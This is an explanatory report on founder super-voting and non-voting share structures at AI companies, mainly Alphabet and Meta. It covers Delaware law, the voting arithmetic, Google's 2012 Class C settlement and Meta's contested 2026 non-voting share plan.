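# Founder super-voting shares and dual-class control at AI companies

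## How a founder can hold most of the votes with little of the stock

A company with dual-class stock issues two or more classes of shares that carry different numbers of votes. Founders usually keep the class with more votes and sell the other to the public, so they can still choose the board of directors long after outside investors own most of the business. Families in newspapers, carmaking and cable television used versions of dual-class stock well before technology founders did. Founders now use it to control several companies that build advanced AI, including Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that show the practice is spreading. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more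 than one class of stock. Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### What a share gives its owner

A share is a bundle of legal rights. In the Delaware Court of Chancery ruling *Colon v. Bumble, Inc*, Laster (2023) names the rights to vote, sell and sue as the most familiar. The owner also gets dividends when the board declares them and, if the company winds up, a proportionate part of whatever remains after it pays its creditors. To understand control, it helps to sort these rights into an economic claim on the company (the equity) and a vote.

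Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share has one vote unless the company's charter, its founding legal document, says otherwise. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* permits classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights, and allows the number of votes to depend on outside events. At Bumble, a dating-app company, each share carries one vote for most holders but ten if it belongs to the founder or to Blackstone, the company's largest outside investor. A shareholder challenged this arrangement in court, and the judge, Laster, upheld it.

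### What a majority of the votes can do

Shareholders vote mainly on directors. Directors are elected by plurality unless a company adopts another rule, so anyone with more than half of the votes can fill every seat that comes up. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* also allows a majority to remove directors before their terms end, with or without cause, though the default rule requires cause if directors serve staggered terms. The same majority can defeat any proposal from other shareholders, such as a request for a report on a product's risks or an end to the founder's extra votes.

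To change the charter, the board must first adopt a resolution in favour of the change. Holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must then approve it under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, and a class of stock whose own rights would suffer gets a separate vote. A holder with enough votes can approve the change by signed written consent instead of at a meeting, and the other shareholders can learn of it afterwards. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), holding companies of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, used such a consent in October 2026 to approve a new class of non-voting shares.

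A person or group with this much power is called a controlling shareholder, or controller. Half of the votes is a safe threshold, but a smaller share can be enough. On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel said that perhaps 30% is enough for effective control. This is partly because some shareholders don't vote. If a founder has 30 of every 100 votes and only 42 of the other 70 are cast, the founder needs just over 6 of those 42 to carry an ordinary proposal. Charter changes are harder to win this way because absent votes count against them. Under Delaware's statute, someone with at least a third of the votes who also exercises managerial authority can count as a controller if the combination amounts in practice to majority power.

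### What votes cannot do

Delaware law gives the job of running a company from day to day to the board, not to whoever holds most of the votes. In 2015 the Court of Chancery struck down a majority stockholder's bylaw that would have let shareholders remove officers over the board's objection. According to *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note on the case by the law firm Buchanan, the court found that the bylaw would have allowed shareholders to make business decisions that belong to directors.

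A majority holder who dislikes the managers' decisions therefore has to act through the board. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), the board of Allegro Development had replaced its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, even though he held a majority of the votes. Klaassen responded with a written consent meant to remove two directors and fill three seats, and the two sides went to court over who was in charge. The restriction seldom matters to a founder who is already chief executive and has a friendly board.

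Voting control does not free a controller from fiduciary duty either. This is the legal obligation of directors and controllers to act loyally for the company and all its shareholders rather than for private gain. As Laster explains in the Bumble ruling, a charter can take away a share's vote but not its owner's right to sue over disloyalty. When a controller wants a deal with the company, the board often appoints a special committee, a group of independent directors who negotiate with the controller on the company's behalf and can reject the deal. Without such safeguards, a court may review the deal under entire fairness, Delaware's strictest test.

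These protections are much stronger against self-dealing than against bad or eccentric judgment. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) point out in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that decisions about strategy, acquisitions and the choice of chief executive fall under the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to the people who made them. Most decisions about how to develop and release an AI system would presumably fall under the same rule.

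### Ten-vote shares

The commonest device is the super-voting share, a share with more than one vote and usually ten. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *b* of the equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder then has 10*b* votes for every 1 − *b* votes in other hands, so:

founder's share of the votes = 10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*)

A founder with 40% of the equity has 87% of the votes, and one with 20% has 71%. The founder keeps a majority as long as 10*b* is larger than 1 − *b*, which means *b* must be larger than 1/11, or about 9.1%. Bebchuk and Kastiel check this with a company of 1,000 shares. A controller with 91 ten-vote shares casts 910 votes, and the public, with the other 909 shares, casts 909.

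If each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes instead of ten, the threshold for a majority of the votes is 1/(*k* + 1) of the stock. American stock exchanges set no upper limit on *k*. Lyft and Pinterest went public with twenty votes per founder share, and the games company Zynga with seventy.

| Votes per founder share | Equity needed for half of the votes | The same, with one non-voting share issued for every voting share |
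| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and their share of the equity. The title of Gioino (2026), *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, gives both figures for Meta, where the wedge is 48 percentage points. The wedge can mislead because it does not keep growing as a founder sells. With ten-vote shares, it peaks at about 52 points, when the founder owns roughly 24% of the company, and falls to 41 points at the 9.1% threshold. A founder with a narrower wedge can therefore also have much less money at stake, so the equity figure is worth checking separately.

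Super-voting shares normally turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them. Bebchuk and Kastiel identified 122 dual-class companies with a secure controller in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American stocks, in 2017, and found a conversion clause at 92% of them. Conversion benefits the public by preventing outsiders from buying the founder's extra votes, but it also slows the founder's loss of power. For example, a founder might own 40 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, while the other 60 shares have one vote each. If the founder sold half of the 40 and the buyers kept ten votes per share, the founder would drop to 43.5% of the votes. With conversion, the founder would still have 71.4%.

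The founder's share of the vote rises even more when other holders of ten-vote shares sell. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which a founder and a venture capital fund each own 10 with ten votes apiece, and the other 80 carry one vote each. The founder starts with 35.7% of the votes. When the fund sells out, as such funds generally do within a few years of a listing, its shares drop to one vote each, and the founder's share of the vote rises to 52.6% without the founder buying any stock.

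### Non-voting shares

A non-voting share carries the ordinary claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. A company can issue such shares to raise cash, pay for acquisitions or recruit staff without diluting anyone's control. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) lists these three uses for Meta's new class.

In the company with 1,000 shares, the founder's 91 ten-vote shares carry barely a majority of the votes. If the company gives every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they already own, the founder has 182 of 2,000 shares, which is still 9.1% of the equity. The founder can then sell the 91 new shares and keep all 910 votes with about 4.5% of the equity. The threshold for a voting majority has halved, from 1/11 of the equity to 1/22. It would also halve if the company instead sold 1,000 new non-voting shares to outsiders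 and the founder sold nothing.

A company can distribute non-voting shares more than once if its charter authorizes enough of them. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that a controller who initially needed 10% of the equity to keep control would need only 0.2% after the company distributed fifty non-voting shares for each existing share. They treat non-voting stock as the limiting case of super-voting stock, with an infinite ratio of votes between the two classes.

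### A fixed percentage of the vote

Both of those devices still require the founder to keep some equity. A third removes or nearly removes that requirement by writing a percentage of the vote into the charter. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company regardless of how much stock it owns, and it kept that 40% as its stake fell from 12% of the equity in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. The Roberts family similarly has a third of the votes at Comcast with less than 1% of the equity. Comcast's charter gives the family fifteen votes per share and adjusts everyone else's votes to keep the family at a third, which in 2017 left public shareholders with about 0.06 of a vote per share.

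AI and data companies have adopted variants of dual-class control. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote and no economic rights. The *Registration Statement on Form S-1* of Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, describes a special class of stock with a variable number of votes, which the three founders would keep in a voting trust.

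A charter can also let one class of stock elect a fixed share of the directors, instead of giving it a fixed share of the votes. At the New York Times Company, the controlling family's class elects 70% of the directors, although Bebchuk and Kastiel put the family's equity at less than 11%. Among the companies in their sample that fixed control in the charter, far more fixed the share of directors than the share of votes.

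### The claim for founder control, and the worry about it

When founders of AI companies defend such arrangements, they usually argue that their votes let the company forgo profit for a mission. A board that holds back a product it considers unsafe, for example, makes the shares less valuable, at least for a while. Outside investors who have the votes can replace that board or sell the company to someone who will, but they cannot do so if a founder who believes in the mission has the votes instead.

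The usual academic defenses of dual-class stock give outside shareholders reason to hope they will do well in the end. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, who argue that a talented founder with secure control can carry out a strategy freely and so produce superior returns. They also cite Daniel Fischel, who discusses the claim that dual-class stock makes long-term planning easier. These defenses are harder to apply to a company that forgoes profit for a mission, because it may never make up the loss to those shareholders.

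The rival worry is that the votes protect a person, whatever that person comes to want. Bebchuk and Kastiel illustrate this with an action that would bring a controller a private benefit worth $100 million but reduce the company's value by more than that. A controller with 25% of the equity bears a quarter of the loss, and so gains from the action if the loss is less than $400 million. A controller with 5% gains if the loss is less than $2 billion. In general, a controller who owns a fraction *a* of the equity and receives a private benefit *B* gains whenever the company's loss is smaller than *B*/*a*.

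The controller's benefit can be non-financial. One of their examples is a strategy that would improve the controller's reputation, or would "move the world in a direction that the controller favors", which is uncomfortably close to a description of a mission. A founder with 4.5% of the equity pays less than five cents of each dollar the company gives up, and the other shareholders pay the rest, whether the founder is delaying a dangerous product or spending the company's money on a personal obsession. A small stake therefore makes it cheaper for a founder to put any personal aim before profit, not only a mission.

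Bebchuk and Kastiel are long-standing critics of dual-class stock, and Bebchuk submitted an expert report in litigation over an earlier Facebook plan for non-voting shares. Their model describes what a controller is free to do, not what any particular founder will do, and a founder with firm principles might never use that freedom badly. But the owner of an ordinary ten-vote share keeps all ten votes even if those principles change. In a suit to block Meta's new non-voting shares, some shareholders say that Zuckerberg "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

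## Google and Alphabet: the founders' letter and the first non-voting shares

Google sold its first shares to the public in 2004. Buyers got Class A stock with one vote per share, while Larry Page, Sergey Brin and other early holders kept Class B stock with ten. The prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors, included a letter in which Page and Brin explained why they wanted this control.

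Google's founders promised in their *Founders' IPO Letter* to run the company for the long term. They would give no earnings forecasts and would accept weaker short-term results for better ones later. They also planned to make risky bets, such as a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. Even so, they usually expected projects to show some benefit within a year or two, and looked at scenarios only three to five years ahead. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that Google would do better in the end by doing good for the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains.

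Page and Brin wanted ten-vote stock to make Google harder for outsiders to take over or influence. They said openly that new investors would share in the profits but have little say over strategy. After the offering, the two founders and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have 37.6% of the votes, and all senior executives and directors together would have 61.4%. The founders expected their own share of the votes to grow as stock changed hands, and by 2013 the two of them together had a majority.

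The founders also justified the dual-class structure by appealing to a mission. They believed that society should have free and unbiased access to good information, that Google therefore had "a responsibility to the world", and that this structure would help it meet that responsibility. They expected this to make shareholders richer too, but did not say which aim would come first if the two conflicted in the long run. They also did not make the promises a condition of the stock.

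Page and Brin's main models were newspaper companies. They cited the New York Times Company, the Washington Post Company and Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, where they thought dual-class stock had protected serious reporting from swings in quarterly results. *In praise of two-tier ownership* (Lashinsky, 2007) recounts that three years later, a Morgan Stanley fund manager was pressing the New York Times Company to give up its structure, and News Corp was bidding for Dow Jones. The Bancroft family had the votes to refuse the bid, but sold to News Corp that year. A commentator in The Independent later complained that the New York Times and Washington Post companies were in decline and outside investors could do nothing about it. In both cases, dual-class stock left the decision to the controlling family.

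### Why Google created a share without a vote

By 2012 Page and Brin's share of Google's votes was slowly shrinking as the company grew. Google paid employees partly in stock and could use stock to buy companies, and each new Class A share added a vote that the founders did not have. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, Page named these two uses of stock as the threat to their control. The founders were also halfway through a plan to sell some of their own shares, which lose their extra votes when sold. By contrast, when a company buys back and retires the public's voting shares, the founders' percentage of the vote rises.

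According to figures in Lee (2015), *Protecting Public Shareholders*, Google had about 271 million Class A shares and 61 million Class B shares in April 2013. Page and Brin owned about 49.3 million of the Class B shares, which gave them 56% of the votes with 15% of the equity. By these figures, they would have lost their majority if Google had issued about 105 million more Class A shares, increasing its total stock by nearly a third, or if they had sold about 9.5 million of their own shares, a fifth of what they had. Page wrote that there was "no particular urgency" and that the change would affect governance only over the very long term.

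Google gave every shareholder one non-voting Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they owned. The distribution itself did not change anyone's percentage of the votes or the equity, and Google could then use Class C stock for pay and acquisitions. Facebook, now Meta, proposed a similar dividend in 2016 but dropped the plan in 2017, and Zuckerberg did not approve another non-voting class until 2026.

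Such a dividend would normally let founders sell the new shares and keep every vote. A special committee considered the plan for 15 months and negotiated a rule, known as stapling, to prevent this. A founder who sells a Class C share must also sell a Class B share or convert one into Class A. For example, a founder with 100 Class B shares and 100 Class C shares has 1,000 votes. If the founder sells 20 Class C shares and converts 20 Class B shares, 820 votes remain. Stapling was already in the plan that Google announced in April 2012, before shareholders won anything in court.

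The plan needed a majority of all the votes. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, told shareholders he expected it to pass because the founders and Schmidt held that majority and supported it. Bloxham (2012), in *Et tu, Google?*, objected that the plan could therefore dilute the other shareholders' future votes without their consent. At the meeting in June 2012, according to Lee, 85.3% of Class A shareholders voted against the plan, but it still passed.

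### The lawsuit and the settlement

Class A shareholders sued in Delaware, calling the plan "a thinly veiled attempt" to entrench the founders without any legitimate business purpose (quoted in Compass Lexecon's *Google Inc. Class C Shareholder Litigation*, 2013). Compass Lexecon, an economics consultancy, worked for the defence, and its president, Daniel Fischel, testified that the economic evidence did not support the shareholders' claims. Google argued that founder control had protected management from short-term pressure and so made the company more valuable.

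The shareholders faced a difficult precedent. In *Williams v. Geier*, the Delaware Supreme Court had refused to apply entire fairness to a new voting plan at Milacron, a family-controlled company. The plan strengthened the family's control in practice, but on its face it treated all shareholders alike, as Google's dividend did. The two sides in the Google case settled, and the judge, Leo Strine, approved the settlement in October 2013. Strine thought Google's founders had most likely proposed the dividend to lengthen their control. He had some sympathy for the argument that this would benefit Google, but said the same argument would be laughable with some founders or families.

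The settlement made stapling much harder to waive. Under the original terms, a majority of the independent directors could have waived it. Now a committee of independent directors must recommend a waiver, and every director except Page and Brin must approve it. The company must also announce the waiver 30 days ahead so that shareholders have time to sue. If they do, the company must defend it under the entire fairness standard.

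Google also agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded below Class A over the first year. It would owe nothing if the average discount was less than 1%. For a discount between 1% and 2%, it would pay a fifth of the difference. The fraction rose in steps until Google owed the full difference at 5%, where the payment was capped. Associated Press' *Stock split could cost Google over $500 million* (2015) put the maximum at $7.5 billion. Google had expected the two prices to stay close because Class A holders could not outvote the founders. An analyst in Federal News Network's version of the story took the actual gap, between 1% and 2%, as proof that voting rights have market value. In May 2015 Google paid $522 million, with $47 million in cash and the rest in about 853,000 more non-voting shares.

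Lee considers the settlement inadequate. Stapling ends if the founders' combined votes fall below 34%, and it does not resume if they later buy Class A shares to rebuild their position. More seriously, stapling applies only to shares the founders sell. Google can still issue Class C stock to employees and to the owners of companies it buys, and Lee thinks ordinary stock issued for these purposes would have been the main cause of the founders' dilution.

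Lee estimates that the plan cost Class A shareholders $10.9 billion and that the settlement gave back $3.3 billion. The first figure is based on the week after the announcement, when Google's share price fell 7.9% and the Nasdaq index fell 1.6%. This is weak evidence because Google announced the plan and its quarterly results on the same day, and investors were reacting to both. Lee also offers a smaller estimate. Class A shares traded on average 1.65% above Class C shares in 2014, which made the votes worth about $2.6 billion. On 2 June 2026 the gap was just under 1%.

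### The founders' votes after they left office

Alphabet became Google's parent company in 2015 and took over Google's obligations under the settlement. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) shows Page with 27.4% of the votes and Brin with 25.3%, or 52.7% together.

The proxy statement leaves out Class C stock, so the founders' equity has to be estimated from other sources. Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), a copy of a regulatory filing, lists about 360 million Class C shares for Brin. Stapling requires Page to own at least as many Class C shares as Class B shares, and he has 389 million Class B shares. Based on the total share count in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), the two founders' stake is at least 12.3% of the equity. The wedge is about 40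 percentage points, or less if Page owns more Class C stock than the minimum.

Leaving office has not reduced the founders' control. ICCR's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote*, a shareholder proposal written after they stepped down, put them at just over 51% of the votes with less than 13% of the stock. Their share of the votes now appears to be slightly higher. Alphabet's employee stock plan uses only Class C shares, so stock pay no longer dilutes the founders' votes, and any buybacks of Class A shares raise their percentage.

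The founders' use of their votes has changed since 2004. Page and Brin then asked investors to bet on a team that met daily and ran the company together, and the votes protected that team from outsiders. Now the founders can use their votes to choose who runs Alphabet and to defeat proposals such as one for equal voting in June 2026, which had estimated outside support of 96%. The board's executive committee, made up of Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not meet in 2025.

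### Selling shares to pay for AI

Alphabet expected to spend between $180 billion and $190 billion on capital projects in 2026 and sought part of its funding by selling stock. Its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), dated 2 June, describes a public sale of equal numbers of Class A and Class C shares for about $18 billion. Alphabet also offered $16.75 billion of preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares after about three years. Berkshire Hathaway, whose dual-class stock the founders had cited in 2004, agreed to buy another $10 billion of shares. Alphabet planned to use the money for general purposes, including AI infrastructure. A separate programme allowed it to sell up to $40 billion more over time, mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

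Alphabet told investors, correctly, that the new Class A shares would not materially affect the founders' voting power. The public sale and the Berkshire purchase add about 40 million votes to the existing 14.2 billion, which lowers Page and Brin's combined share of the vote from 52.7% to 52.6%. If Alphabet also sold the whole $40 billion as Class A stock at the June price, they would still have about 52%. If they sold none of their shares, they would lose their majority only after Alphabet had issued roughly 780 million new Class A shares, worth about $280 billion at that price. Alphabet could avoid this by issuing non-voting Class C shares instead. The settlement requires the board to consider ending non-voting stock only when the founders' combined votes fall below 15%, and the board may decide to keep it.

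### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, for $600 million in 2014 (Analytics India Magazine, *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*). DeepMind's leaders later spent at least two years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). DeepMind's managers did not think a single company should control the powerful AI they were working on (Fudzilla, *Google calls off Deepmind talks*, 2021). Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

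These reports attribute the refusal to Google and Alphabet, not to Page or Brin personally. But the two founders could have elected a board that favoured independence, and no outside shareholder could have stopped them. Alphabet had ordinary business reasons to refuse, since it would have given up control of a valuable laboratory that its shareholders had paid for. A company without a controlling founder might well have refused too, so the episode is poor evidence that founder control made things worse for DeepMind.

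Page and Brin's voting majority protects Alphabet's leadership from its shareholders, whereas DeepMind wanted protection from Alphabet itself. A laboratory inside such a company can pursue its own mission only as far as the parent allows, unless it has legal rights that the parent cannot withdraw. Google paid for DeepMind's research through an early period without income, which was the kind of patience the founders had promised in 2004, but this did not require Google to give up authority over what DeepMind built.

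DeepMind has since lost more of its separate identity. By August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis had given up the title of chief executive and nobody had replaced him, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Google described his new role as an expanded one focused on science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

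## Meta: Zuckerberg's majority and the non-voting shares of 2026

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, went public in May 2012, a month after Google announced its non-voting shares. Like Google, it sold one-vote Class A shares to the public, while Mark Zuckerberg and other early holders kept ten-vote Class B shares. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at 53.7% in 2013 and about 60.6% in October 2026, when he owned about 13.4% of the equity.

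Meta pays its staff partly in new one-vote shares, so Zuckerberg's share of the vote would normally have fallen over thirteen years. Meta offset the dilution by buying back Class A stock, including $26.3 billion of it in 2025. For example, if all of Zuckerberg's 13.4% stake were ten-vote stock, then in a company with 100 shares he would have 134 votes and everyone else would have 86.6, giving him 60.7% of the vote. If the company bought and retired five of the one-vote shares, he would have 62.2% without spending anything himself. Companies often use buybacks to return cash to shareholders, so Meta may not have chosen them to protect Zuckerberg's votes. But as long as it had spare cash for buybacks, it could pay staff in stock without reducing his share of the vote.

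He also gained when other early holders sold their Class B shares. Zuckerberg now seems to control nearly all the remaining Class B shares. His 60.6% of the vote equals about 341 million of them, and Meta (2026) counted 342 million at its annual meeting in May 2026. Class A shares at that meeting carried 1.76 billion votes and Class B shares 3.42 billion. Because many small holders didn't take part, Class B had about two-thirds of the votes represented there.

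### The plan that Facebook dropped in 2017

In April 2016 Facebook proposed a dividend of two non-voting Class C shares for every existing share. If Zuckerberg sold all his new shares, he could keep a majority of the votes with 1/33 of the equity instead of 1/11. A special committee of directors had negotiated the plan with him.

A shareholder sued on 29 April, calling Facebook's plan to issue new stock an unfair deal to entrench Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *Facebook Hit With Lawsuit Over Plan To Issue New Stock* (2016). The plan then passed only because of Zuckerberg's own votes. Holders of more than 70% of the disinterested shares voted against it, according to Libbey's *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (2026).

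Much of the legal challenge concerned what the committee had failed to ask for. In the *File Stamped Facebook Complaint* (2016), shareholders objected that the committee had not obtained the right for Class A holders to elect even one independent director. They also objected that it had obtained no compensation for those holders, although Google had agreed to pay its Class C holders if their shares traded at a discount. The shareholders argued that Zuckerberg would get perpetual control, a benefit nobody else would share.

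Facebook abandoned the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial, so the original lawsuit never produced a judgment on the committee's conduct. An investment fund later sued over the money Facebook had spent on the attempt. According to Courthouse News, the fund alleged that the committee's members had "deliberately sabotaged the negotiations", were hopelessly biased or had otherwise disregarded their duties.

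Zuckerberg kept his voting majority for nine years after Meta dropped the 2016 plan, without any non-voting shares. The plan looks unnecessary in hindsight, though nobody could have been sure then that Meta would have so much cash for buybacks.

### Why Meta wanted outside money

According to Gerut, Meta decided in late 2025 that it would need outside capital to help pay for AI. It then stopped buying back shares, and by October 2026 it had bought none for four quarters. It recorded $21 billion in stock-based pay over the first nine months of 2026, so new shares were diluting Zuckerberg's stake with no buybacks to offset them.

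Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. The company expected capital spending of $135 billion to $140 billion for all of 2026.

Management gave the board its forecasts in May. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, reports from Meta's filing that the company expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as the autumn of 2026. Meta announced an equity sale in October. Reports of its size range from $95 billion to $97.5 billion, the figure given by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026).

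Zuckerberg told the special committee that he would not support a significant equity financing that reduced his voting power. A board normally doesn't need shareholder approval to issue stock that the charter already authorises, but his refusal mattered because he chooses the board.

The committee accepted that Meta had enough capital for its current needs. It argued that Meta should act in 2026 because Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were all raising money for AI, and investors would have less to offer a company that waited. This is a plausible reason to raise money early, but it doesn't explain why the new shares should have no votes.

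### How much room the majority left

In the company with 100 shares, Zuckerberg's 134 votes exceed everyone else's by 47.4. Meta could therefore issue about 47% more shares, each with one vote, before he lost his majority. Meta has a little over 2.5 billion shares. At $580.60 each, the reference price in Zuckerberg's agreement with the company, 47% more shares would raise about $700 billion. That fits the figure in Meta's filing, cited by Gerut, for how much equity Meta could have sold before he lost his majority.

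Zuckerberg's majority was therefore in no immediate danger. If Meta sold $97.5 billion of Class A stock at the same price, he would still have about 59% of the votes. Meta could sell several hundred billion dollars of new voting stock and he would remain in control, provided the share price held up. At half the price, Meta would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same sum, and it could raise only about $350 billion before he lost his majority.

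Meta can issue far fewer one-vote shares before Zuckerberg loses his majority if he sells stock too. He had pledged Meta stock to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, his philanthropic organisation with his wife, Priscilla Chan. He also faced Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth proposed on California's November 2026 ballot. Meta estimated that selling enough stock to pay the tax could cut his share of the votes to about 53% (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*). On the assumptions used above, Meta could then issue only about 11% more one-vote shares, worth roughly $170 billion, before he lost his majority.

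A company that expected to raise hundreds of billions could have used up that margin within a few years. This makes the plan easier to understand, but the plan solved Zuckerberg's problem rather than Meta's, since investors would presumably have been at least as willing to buy voting shares.

### Eight months of negotiation

The special committee's three members were Robert Kimmitt, Meta's lead independent director and a former ambassador; Charlie Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not affect his judgment. The committee met 33 times over eight months.

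On 8 July 2026 Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that the tax could force him to sell shares, and noted that he had taken a salary of $1 since 2013. On 3 August his lawyers asked for a pay package like those other founders had recently received. That month he also asked for 20 new Class C shares for each existing share, according to the account of the later lawsuit by Dina. If he had received them and been free to sell them all, he could have kept 60.6% of the votes with about 0.6% of the equity. The committee called the request "excessive" and offered a smaller dividend, which would be just large enough to cover his tax bill and paid only if the tax passed.

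The talks were contentious at several points, and the committee discussed resigning if the two sides could not agree. This was a serious threat because a charter change has to start with the board, and a deal that the independent directors had walked away from would have been hard to defend in court. Zuckerberg could threaten to refuse the financing and to leave California. At a board dinner on 9 September, he said he would put his Palo Alto home on the market four days later and warned the committee that Meta's employees would notice. The two sides agreed terms on 14 September.

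Meta argued that if the tax passed, Zuckerberg "would effectively be paying to serve" as chief executive. The phrase is a little misleading because the tax depended on his wealth and residence, so he would have owed it even if he resigned. The shareholders who later sued pointed out that the tax applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so moving in September would not have exempted him. He might still have wanted to leave before California proposed another such tax, and the directors might reasonably have worried about a chief executive who lived far from headquarters.

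The committee negotiated Zuckerberg down from 20 new shares to one and avoided a pay package. But he refused its request for a sunset clause, a charter term that would eventually end his extra votes, and the committee also gave up its condition about the tax. California's voters rejected Proposition 40 in November, as Libbey reports, and the agreement with Zuckerberg stayed in place.

### What Zuckerberg can sell

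Meta's board approved the new charter on 19 October. The next day, Zuckerberg holding companies with 315.8 million Class B shares, or 56.1% of the votes, approved it by written consent. In its *Schedule 14C*, Meta told the remaining shareholders that there would be no meeting and they did not need to do anything.

The charter takes effect on 19 January 2027. Within five business days of that date, Meta planned to give shareholders one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they held. Meta could then issue more Class C shares without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power.

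Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes a separate contract, the Founder Alignment Agreement, that limits Zuckerberg's own sales. He may sell 20% of his new Class C shares immediately. The other 80% are stapled, as at Google, so he can sell them only if he also sells or converts voting shares. If he gives up Class B shares at some other time, he earns credits toward later sales of stapled stock.

After the dividend, half of Zuckerberg's 13.4% equity stake would be in Class C shares. Selling a fifth of them would reduce his stake by 1.34 percentage points, to about 12.1%, and he would keep all his votes.

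The stapling also expires gradually, which may matter more in the long run. For each quarter that Zuckerberg works full-time as an executive or as executive chair, Meta releases another 2.5% of the Class C shares he received in the dividend. The last stapled shares would be released after 32 such quarters, or eight years. He could then sell all his dividend shares and keep the same votes while owning half as much of the company. Google's founders accepted a stricter rule that covered all their Class C shares and had no release schedule.

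| Zuckerberg's position | Share of equity | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the dividend | 13.4% | 60.6% |
| After selling the 20% of Class C that is free at once | 12.1% | 60.6% |
| After eight years, if all his Class C from the dividend has become free and he has sold it | 6.7% | 60.6% |
| Under his August request, if he had been free to sell all the new shares | 0.6% | 60.6% |

The table assumes that Meta issues no other voting stock and makes no buybacks, and that he sells none of his Class B shares.

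In return, Zuckerberg promised to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for eight years while he leads the company, except in "material unforeseen circumstances". The promise doesn't prevent him from resigning. The release of his shares gives him a reason to stay, but he would lose little by taking a break. Quarters away don't count towards the release schedule, and the quarters that do count need not be consecutive.

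The agreement also provides for further Class C dividends to all shareholders, one each time the share price doubles from $580.60, if returns have averaged at least 10% a year. A 10% annual return is roughly the long-run average for American shares and doubles an investment in a little over seven years, so these price targets are less demanding than Meta suggests by calling them extraordinary. Doubling several times would still be hard for a company as large as Meta.

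These later dividends could leave Zuckerberg with more stapled shares than voting shares, in which case he would have to give up proportionally fewer votes for each share he sold. With 100 voting shares, 200 stapled shares and no credits, for example, he would need to convert half a Class B share for each Class C share he sold.

Meta also argues that the arrangement saves money. Its directors have long held that Zuckerberg needs no pay because his large stake aligns his interests with those of other shareholders, and the *Schedule 14C* repeats this as a reason for the plan. That reason fits poorly with the agreement, which lets him sell half of that stake over eight years without losing any votes.

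### The lawsuit and the April trial

Two steamfitters' union funds and two individual investors sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 27 October. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder, and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms. They say he could immediately sell stock worth about $23.8 billion. They allege that he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block new voting shares and to leave the state. They also say the committee's members were not independent of him, and that Xu had given at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax.

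Meta answers that its board approved the plan unanimously, on the recommendation of a committee of independent directors. It also says that the new class gives it more ways to raise money as AI drives its business, and that shareholders will benefit. The record of the talks shows that the committee rejected Zuckerberg's first request and discussed resigning, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to please him. But the outcome preserved his majority and gave public shareholders no separate vote.

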